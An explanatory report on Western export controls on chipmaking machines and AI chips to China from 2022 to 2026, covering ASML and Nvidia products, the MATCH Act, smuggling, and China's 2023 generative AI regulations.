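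China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. Stockpiling was one reason, but ASML said that most of the third-quarter shipments filled orders from 2022 or earlier, largely for machines to make older kinds of chips, and that it could now deliver them because customers elsewhere had delayed theirs. Machines the Dutch were about to restrict probably made up a much smaller share of ASML's sales.

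The older immersion models were a bigger gap in the restrictions than the delay. Chinese companies bought about 15% of the equipment ASML sold in 2022 and 40% in 2024, when the rules had been in force for months, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The article also cites an estimate that Chinese factories had at least 340 DUV machines in late 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023. If that is right, more than half of them arrived after the Dutch had stopped licensing most sales of the newest models. The estimate does not show how many make AI chips. Factories also use these machines for the cheaper chips in cars and household appliances, and China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips.

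The third gap was servicing. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates to stay precise, so controlling servicing gives a government some influence over machines already sold. The Dutch rule did cover specially designed parts, software and technical know-how for the listed machines. But both allies still let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories, including models the companies could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA could not do the same. ChinaTalk calls this a major gap, which seems right, since a machine delivered in 2023 can keep making chips for many years if ASML services it.

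### How American law reached older Dutch machines

Washington closed part of the gap itself. American export rules normally apply to a foreign machine bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. In its rule of 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security cut that share to zero for immersion machines with an alignment error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, just above the Dutch threshold, if they were going to factories that make advanced chips. A single controlled American component was now enough to bring such a machine under the rules, and the light sources in ASML's DUV machines come from its subsidiary in San Diego.

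ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) describes the effect as a restriction on some "mid critical" immersion machines for a limited number of advanced factories. A Chinese factory making older chips could therefore still buy the same ASML machine that an advanced factory needed American permission to buy.

The American rule exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself. The Dutch government used this exemption in September 2024, when it added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its own list. *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (ASML, 2024) explains that ASML then had to apply for licences for these machines to the Dutch government rather than the American one. The Netherlands had regained control of these licensing decisions by bringing its list closer to the American one. It promised to judge each application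 on its merits, and *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) stresses that the change was not an export ban.

| ASML machines | Who controlled sales to China |
| --- | --- |
| EUV | The Netherlands, which has refused licences since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion machines | The Netherlands, from September 2023 |
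| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | The United States for some advanced factories under the October 2023 rule, then the Netherlands from September 2024 |

Companies have an incentive to design around limits of this kind. In April 2026, critics in Congress complained that ASML planned to revive a discontinued immersion machine, the NXT:1965i, and sell it to Chinese factories because it fell outside the existing thresholds.

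### Taiwan and South Korea

Before the January talks, Taiwan had publicly promised to help enforce the American rule on foreign-made chips. South Korea's position was more awkward because Samsung and SK Hynix, its two big memory companies, owned large factories in China. Soon after the October 2022 rule, the United States let South Korean and Taiwanese companies keep equipping their plants in China for a year. A senior Commerce Department official said in February 2023 that the department would probably cap how advanced those plants could become.

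In June two Republican senators, Rubio and Hawley (2023), objected to a reported plan to extend the permissions, saying it would gut the controls. The department went ahead and in October gave Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended approval. South Korea also expected little harm from the Japanese rules, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Equipment Export Restrictions*.

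### Beijing's countermeasures

China first tried to dissuade the two allies from joining the restrictions, but neither backed down. Its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper in March 2023 that China "won't just swallow this". The foreign minister, Qin Gang, reminded his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once held back Japan's chip industry. In May the commerce ministry called Japan's measures an abuse of export controls and urged Tokyo to drop them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023).

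China's formal complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) targeted only the United States. In December 2022 China requested consultations, the first stage of a dispute, arguing that the controls were a disguised trade restriction meant to preserve the American lead in technology. The request did not oblige the United States to change anything. Even a later ruling would have been hard to enforce, because American objections to new judges had left the WTO's appeals body without enough members to hear cases since 2019. The complaint helped China put its case to other governments but had almost no effect on the United States. In April 2023 Chinese officials also asked the WTO to watch the three-country arrangement more closely.

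Action against individual American companies did more damage. China opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, in March 2023. On 21 May the CAC announced that Micron had failed the review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. Chinese companies could get memory chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and domestic suppliers, so losing Micron would hurt China less than losing ASML.

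Micron told investors in June 2023 that the decision put about half of its sales to Chinese customers at risk, a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron was ending sales of server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. American politicians also worried that other suppliers would replace Micron, the same problem Washington had just tried to solve for chipmaking machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) asked the Commerce Department whether it could use American anti-boycott law to stop other companies from supporting the Chinese ban.

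Chinese competition officials could also hold up mergers. Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower in August 2023 after China failed to approve it, and had to pay Tower $353 million. It isn't certain that the delay was retaliation, but CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* lists blocked mergers among the effective responses that Beijing had used with little downside for itself.

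On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule, China announced that exporters of gallium and of germanium, which is used in optical equipment and some chips, would need licences from 1 August. China dominated the supply of both metals, and the controls affected the allies directly because Japan and the Netherlands were among the biggest buyers of Chinese gallium. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, described the measure as potentially related to the Dutch controls, and the timing makes that plausible. On 20 October, three days after the new American rules, China announced that graphite exporters would need licences from 1 December. Graphite is mainly used in electric car batteries, so this measure posed little threat to chipmakers.

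In August 2023 Chinese customs recorded no exports of gallium or germanium, because exporters were still waiting for licences. Shipments resumed that autumn. Buyers had some warning and bought extra in July, so the immediate effects were mostly delays, higher prices and paperwork. The licences also gave Beijing information about who used its metals and the means to cut them off later. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States in response to another round of American controls. It suspended that ban in November 2025.

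In December 2023, China banned exports of some of the technology for processing rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. CSIS had reported that spring that China was considering limits on this technology. China refined 85% of the world's rare earth supply in 2021. The ban made it harder for other countries to build their own refineries, but didn't stop them from buying the metals.

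### Did the coalition hold?

There is good evidence that the coalition held on the most advanced machines. Neither ally backed down after Beijing's threats, and the Dutch government extended its list in 2024 and replaced it again from April 2025, according to Staatscourant (2025). ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so Chinese factories have had to use DUV machines for work that other chipmakers do with EUV. Using DUV for this work takes more steps and ruins more chips. Industry insiders say about 40% of the chips made this way are usable, compared with the normal 80%, according to the Hindustan Times article. A broker quoted in the article doubts that Chinese companies can make their chips any smaller with the tools they have.

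China could still get DUV machines, which are one step below the most advanced, mostly through legal sales. IO+ reports that Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. The Netherlands could have restricted the older immersion models in 2023, as Japan did, but left them out for another year and then licensed them case by case. The allied rules seem to have been fairly effective at limiting how advanced Chinese chips could be, but much less effective at limiting how many China could make. Chinese companies used some of these DUV machines to produce AI chips for Huawei.

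American politicians have tended to blame the allies for gaps in the restrictions. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and put American companies last. The American restrictions on servicing are stronger. But Applied Materials, an American company, still gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, so the American rules also left a large market open.

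### The MATCH Act

The complaint led to a bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Members of both parties introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would give allies a deadline to match American restrictions. If they missed it, the US government would impose the restrictions itself.

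Under the bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, American officials would have 60 days after it became law to identify the machines and Chinese factories it covers. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the supplier countries, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. The Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days, for a total of about eight months. If the talks failed, the department would have to restrict foreign machines itself, much as it did with the older ASML models in October 2023, but for far more equipment.

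Opponents argue that the bill would speed up China's efforts to replace foreign machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic equipment market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Critics also warn that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, Chinese engineers could take them apart and copy them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway.

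The effect of a ban depends largely on whether Chinese companies are already doing all they can to replace foreign chipmaking machines. If they are, further sales mainly help them make more chips until Chinese machines are ready. If they still prefer ASML's machines when they can get them, a ban would give Chinese toolmakers new customers. The growth in Chinese toolmakers' market share fits either account, because it happened while some restrictions were in force and many foreign machines were still on sale.

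China provided 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk, well above the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that people usually cite.

On 18 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill from passing. By contrast, when the Dutch announced their own controls in 2023, they had avoided mentioning either the United States or China.

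By early December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to put the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act had not yet become law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that, as a concession to toolmakers, the bill would no longer ban them from servicing restricted machines in China but would require them to get American permission. How much this helps ASML depends on how often officials grant permission, which the earlier Senate version had required them to refuse.

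China has also prepared for the bill. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If the bill passes, ASML may have to choose between breaking American law and facing penalties in China.

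## Which chips could Chinese developers still get?

For most of 2023, Chinese developers could legally buy Nvidia chips that were almost as good for training AI as the ones Washington had restricted. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections between chips and kept selling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended those sales in October 2023. Chinese companies have since relied on weaker Nvidia chips, stockpiles, rented computers abroad, smuggling and Chinese-made chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to a late-2026 article in Hindustan Times.

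### The two tests of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first test measured processing power. It multiplied the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reached with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the length makes the figures comparable, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. AI developers mostly used 16-bit numbers in 2023, since small rounding errors rarely matter in a neural network.

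The second test measured how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and all the chip's connections except those to its working memory. Thousands of chips work together to train a large model and have to share their results at every step, so if the connections are slow, they spend part of their time waiting.

A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both limits. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, its main AI chip before 2023, lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4% over the first limit. The A100's links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit. Its successor, the H100, performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 15,824, and its links run at 900 gigabytes per second.

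### How the A800 and H800 passed

In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip in China, the A800, which was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, a figure given in Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. In March 2023 Nvidia made the same change to the H100 and called it the H800. The connection to the host computer adds 64 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 128 for the H800, but the totals of 464 and 528 were still below the limit.

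Nvidia left the speed of both chips at AI arithmetic unchanged, so the H800 had more than three times the processing power at which the first test applied, but Nvidia could still sell it to almost any Chinese company. The H800 was far slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI.

The slower links hindered Chinese developers much less than one would expect from the numbers. Nvidia had slowed the links between the eight chips inside a server, but not the network between servers. Engineers could also have a chip send one batch of results while it calculated the next, or divide a model in ways that required less traffic inside the server. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and avoided the method that relies most on fast links, splitting individual layers across chips.

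Tencent estimated in April 2023 that a cluster of H800s would train its largest model in four days, compared with 11 on its previous system. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies were training on H800s without significant problems by late 2023. BIS wrote in its October 2023 rule that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

### The rule of 17 October 2023

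The new rule dropped the bandwidth test, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security summary. Any data-centre chip with enough processing power now needed a licence, however slow its links to other chips were. The processing-power threshold stayed at 4,800, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

BIS also renamed its measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more carefully, because companies had complained that they couldn't tell what counted as an operation. The definition uses the basic step in a neural network, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total:

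TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. So for most purposes, TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length, and the A100 still scores 4,992.

Data sheets can overstate the performance that counts under the export rules. Nvidia lists the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. This assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the developer has set those values to zero. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only ordinary "dense" calculations, so the correct figure for calculating TPP is half as large, about 989.

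The rule's main addition was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area.) BIS wanted to stop companies from getting around the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. The A100, for example, has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. If Nvidia had made a chip half that size, with half the performance, its TPP would have been 2,496, well below the limit of 4,800, and customers could have bought two. But its density would still have been 6.04, above BIS's limit of 5.92.

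For chips that companies design or market for data centres, the two measures combine like this:

| TPP | Performance density | What a seller to China had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Obtain a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Obtain a licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS in advance |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS in advance |
| Any other combination | | Nothing under this rule |

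BIS and other departments had 25 days to object after being notified. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming chip, the RTX 4090, was slightly above that limit, and by the end of the year Nvidia was selling a slower version in China.

The rule also applied to Chinese companies abroad. BIS had seen credible reports that they were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Sellers now needed a licence to supply the most powerful chips, anywhere in the world, to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Selling them to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore became as difficult as selling them to Alibaba in Hangzhou. To make smuggling harder, BIS extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United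 Arab Emirates and Vietnam, although it expected to approve most sales to companies from those countries.

One large gap remained in the controls because Chinese companies could still rent chips in someone else's data centre. BIS knew about this and asked cloud companies for comments on what it should do.

Most of the rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its main data-centre chips applied immediately. This cut short any rush to buy them before the deadline.

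### Why the H20 was legal

By November 2023 Nvidia had designed three new data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density.

The H20 was the most powerful of the three. It does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 line. It uses the same silicon as the H100, which has an area of 814 square millimetres according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. Its performance density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with its TPP. Nvidia could sell it without a licence or a notification.

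The other two chips also fall just within the rule's limits. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of about 3.1. The L2 is not restricted because its TPP of about 1,544 is below 1,600.

Nvidia made the H20 by disabling most of the arithmetic units on a full-size H100. The disabled units still count towards the chip's area, so its performance density fell sharply. A customer would need 6.7 H20s to match the raw computing power of one H100. That is a real obstacle to training, because the customer has to buy, house and power far more chips for the same work.

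But the H20 kept the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, since BIS no longer restricted chips by link speed. Its memory was also larger and faster than the H100's. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists 96 gigabytes of memory running at up to 4.0 terabytes per second. The H100's memory runs at 3.35 terabytes per second.

This made the H20 very good at inference, the running of finished models. A language model writes its answer piece by piece. For each piece, the chip rereads the model's weights from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed is often the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the new chips would be over 20% faster than the H100 at this work, roughly in line with the H20's advantage in memory speed. The 2023 rule was therefore much better at keeping training chips out of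 China than inference chips. That became a bigger problem from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

| Chip | Operations per second at 16 bits (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Could Nvidia sell it to China without a licence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Not under the October 2022 rule |
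| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Not under the October 2022 rule |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Until April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | No |

### Bulk orders and stockpiles

The large Chinese internet companies expected Washington to restrict exports of the A800 and bought as many chips as they could first. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. ByteDance alone had ordered nearly 70,000 A800s for 2024.

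In raw computing power, 100,000 A800s equal about 31,500 H100s. According to unconfirmed reports, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 A100s. The 2023 deliveries would have been enough for several training runs of that size, but four companies were sharing them and also needed chips to serve users.

The October rule blocked most of the chips that Chinese companies still had on order. *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of that month that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024. In November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least "a couple more generations". Kai-Fu Lee said 01.AI had stockpiled about 18 months' worth. Alibaba called off a plan to spin off its cloud business, citing the chip restrictions.

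These stockpiles softened the effect of the controls for a year or two, mainly for companies that could afford to buy early. According to Hindustan Times, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are still believed to have large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are in a much weaker position. A stockpile also loses value as rivals buy better hardware, since an H100 computes more than three times as fast as an A800.

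### The H20 ban and the H200 approvals

The H20 became the main chip that Nvidia could sell in China, and Chinese companies bought it in very large numbers. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip there. BIS used its power to impose a licence requirement on a particular product by writing to a single company, without changing its thresholds. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed, two features that the 2023 rule did not restrict. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use.

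The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August the Trump administration agreed to approve sales in return for 15% of the revenue. The CAC had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials discouraged domestic companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

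On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a rule five weeks later. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case, instead of refusing them by default, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit a rival chip from AMD, the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

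The rule has several conditions:

- China may receive at most half as many units of a chip as the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and the seller must list any remote users from China and certain other countries.

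The easier review applies only to direct exports from the United States to customers in China. Officials still refuse by default if a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre abroad. This may look odd, because the US government can monitor a chip in Malaysia more easily than one in Shenzhen.

The policy was a big change, because the H200 has the same processing power as the H100, one of the chips that the 2022 rule was meant to keep out of China. It also has 6.7 times as much as the H20, whose sale to China the US government had stopped nine months earlier.

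The approvals have had little effect so far, because Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Hindustan Times reports that a large number are said to be in Hong Kong, and that officials could let some through to ease the shortage. Beijing may have judged that a guaranteed market for Huawei mattered more than a temporary increase in computing power, particularly when Washington had already shown that it could cut off sales with a letter.

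### Renting chips

Chinese companies were renting restricted chips within months of the first rule. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, which could not buy advanced American chips because it was on the Entity List, was renting access to A100s. AI-Galaxy, a cloud company in Shanghai, charged $10 an hour for eight A100s. Other companies used data centres abroad.

None of this required a licence, because American export law controlled shipments of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of its calculations. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to address this indirectly with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule imposed worldwide licensing on advanced chips, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains, and would have capped how many most countries could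 receive. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Renting then grew into a major source of supply. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies developed sophisticated operations for training models overseas, in countries such as Malaysia. The Institute for Progress's figure of nearly a quarter refers mainly to this activity. Renting abroad had clear advantages over smuggling because it was legal and the data centre could offer the newest chips with normal technical support.

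### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in mid-November 2026. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which took effect on 19 November.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. This includes access through an intermediary, and an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked data centres (National Law Review, 2026). A data centre also needs permission to start renting chips it already has to a Chinese customer above the limit, even if the original sale did not. Operators already doing this must obtain a licence within 90 days,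 by 17 February 2027.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a Chinese company can rent about 758 of them (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824), or 95 eight-chip servers, before the licence requirement applies. For the H20, the limit is about 5,070 chips.

A cluster of 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day in a large training run, where chips typically achieve around 40% of their top speed. It could reproduce the training run of Yi-34B, the best open Chinese model of 2023, in a little over three weeks. A run the size of GPT-4's would take more than two years. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a total TPP of 32 million, nearly three times the limit. So the threshold leaves plenty of computing power for research, fine-tuning and small models, but makes frontier training on rented chips impractical without a licence.

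The law firms' summaries leave unclear whether the 12 million applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to each customer, a large data centre could still serve many Chinese companies. A developer might also try to rent from several unconnected operators, though it would struggle to train one model across them.

Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's users are. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), if the data centre cannot or will not give enough information about them, the rule presumes that the supplier knows a licence is required. Previously, a supplier could more easily treat the data centre as the final customer.

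The drafters also anticipated a workaround in which a foreign company trains a model and hands it to a Chinese one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that the rule requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

The rule exempts computing that a company uses only for a commercial recommender system, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The operator has to file information with BIS first. The Legal 500 expects the exemption to help some social media and shopping companies. ByteDance and Alibaba would probably be among them, but the details are still unclear. The exemption could be hard to enforce, since chips used for a recommender system can later be used to train a language model.

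It is not yet clear how strict the rule will be. Officials will consider applications case by case and could approve many of them, but BIS has not explained what they will look for. It has also not said what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer within the 90 days. Guo Shan, a consultant quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The licence requirement applies there too, so leasing above the threshold would depend on hiding the real customer.

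### Smuggling

Smuggling seems to have been a small trade in 2023. That June, Reuters reporters found vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market offering A100s for up to $20,000 each, about twice the usual price. The vendors could get only a few at a time, which would suit a university or a start-up but not a company building a large cluster. Reuters also found from public tenders that Chinese universities, state research institutes and military bodies had obtained small batches of restricted chips after the ban. Large companies had little reason to smuggle while they could order H800s from Nvidia.

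Smuggling grew after October 2023, when new US rules barred sales of chips that Chinese developers had been buying legally. Usually, a company in a third country orders servers, claiming they are for its own use, and then sends them to China with false paperwork. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

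The Institute for Progress's estimate that smuggling supplies a fifth of China's computing power has the same weakness. Legal sales appear in company accounts, but researchers have to infer smuggled quantities from court cases, resale markets and gaps in trade data. Even half that share would be a serious failure of enforcement.

To limit smuggling, the November 2026 rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers especially likely to be stops on the way to China. American companies building data centres in these countries are exempt if they report their shipments every month, including the model, quantity and TPP of the chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track its chips' location. Tracking should make new smuggling riskier, but it will not recover chips already in China.

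### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend 910B was the most serious Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips in 2023. Reuters reported in November that Baidu had ordered 1,600 of them for 200 servers in August, two months before the new American rule. The order was worth about 450 million yuan ($62 million), and Huawei had delivered roughly 1,000 of the chips by October. Analysts considered the 910B comparable to Nvidia's chips in raw computing power but behind them in actual performance. Developers who switched also had to move their work from Nvidia's software, which they had used for years, to Huawei's.

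Baidu had been a loyal Nvidia customer, so the order was a sign that Chinese companies were preparing for a complete ban. But its 1,600 chips were less than 2% of the 100,000 A800s that the four internet companies had on order for the same year.

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without advance notice on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The research company TechInsights took the phone apart and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, apparently using only DUV machines. This process was much more advanced than the 16-nanometre level at which the October 2022 controls began.

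A phone processor can't train a frontier model, but the discovery mattered because SMIC could use the same process to make AI chips. China's supply now depended on how many SMIC could make and at what cost, neither of which was clear from the phone.

Some of Huawei's later AI chips came from Taiwan. In October 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC component inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, although TSMC was not allowed to make chips for Huawei. The Chinese company Sophgo had ordered matching components from TSMC. CSIS later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of them before it stopped. This suggests that TSMC, which also supplied Nvidia, was for a time the most important source of Chinese-designed AI chips.

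The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers chip factories and the companies that package and test chips. It requires factories to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips unless there is evidence that they aren't. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is Chinese. In most such cases the designer itself now needs BIS approval.

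In December 2024, BIS also added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to its controls, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit next to the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make most of it.

The broker Everbright Securities estimates that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about twice its share in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. SMIC still has limited capacity and is expanding slowly. The Chinese memory company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of memory that the leading South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

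## What did China's 2023 rules require of a chatbot developer?

A Chinese company with enough chips to train a chatbot still needed clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to release it. Under the Interim Measures, in force from 15 August 2023, the company had to keep the chatbot's answers within the Communist Party's political limits, take responsibility for its training data, carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the CAC. In practice this worked like a licence, though the rules did not call it one. The rules probably delayed some consumer products by months in 2023, but there is much less evidence that they slowed model training.

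### The rules before ChatGPT

China built up its AI regulation through a series of narrow rules. The first covered recommendation algorithms and took effect on 1 March 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan's 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment, traces it to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, which used algorithms to choose what each person read. The party saw this as a threat to its control of public debate. The rule required platforms to promote the party's values, but it also let users turn recommendations off and restricted unfair pricing by algorithm.

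Its most lasting part was the algorithm registry. A company had to file any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, disclose how and on what data it had trained the algorithm, and assess the algorithm's security itself. Companies had ten working days after launch to file, so the filing began as a notification. Each algorithm needed its own filing, and some companies had to make more than five for one app.

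The second rule took effect on 10 January 2023 and covered "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio or video that software generates or alters. Providers had to label content that might mislead people and check each user's identity, for example by phone number or ID card. They also had to file with the registry.

The CAC and two ministries had issued this rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It already covered most of what a chatbot does, so it applied to Baidu when the company presented Ernie Bot in March 2023. But the regulators had written it with deepfakes in mind. A label helps someone watching a fake video more than someone reading a wrong answer. The rule also applied only to services provided over the internet. The CAC decided it needed a new rule.

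### How scholars, companies and ministries shape a rule

Sheehan describes Chinese rule-making on AI as a "policy funnel" with four layers. In the first, something changes in the world. In the second, the party's ideology determines whether the change counts as a problem. Scholars, journalists and companies argue over solutions in the third, and ministries bargain over the text in the fourth. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and most of the work on the AI rules happened in the last two.

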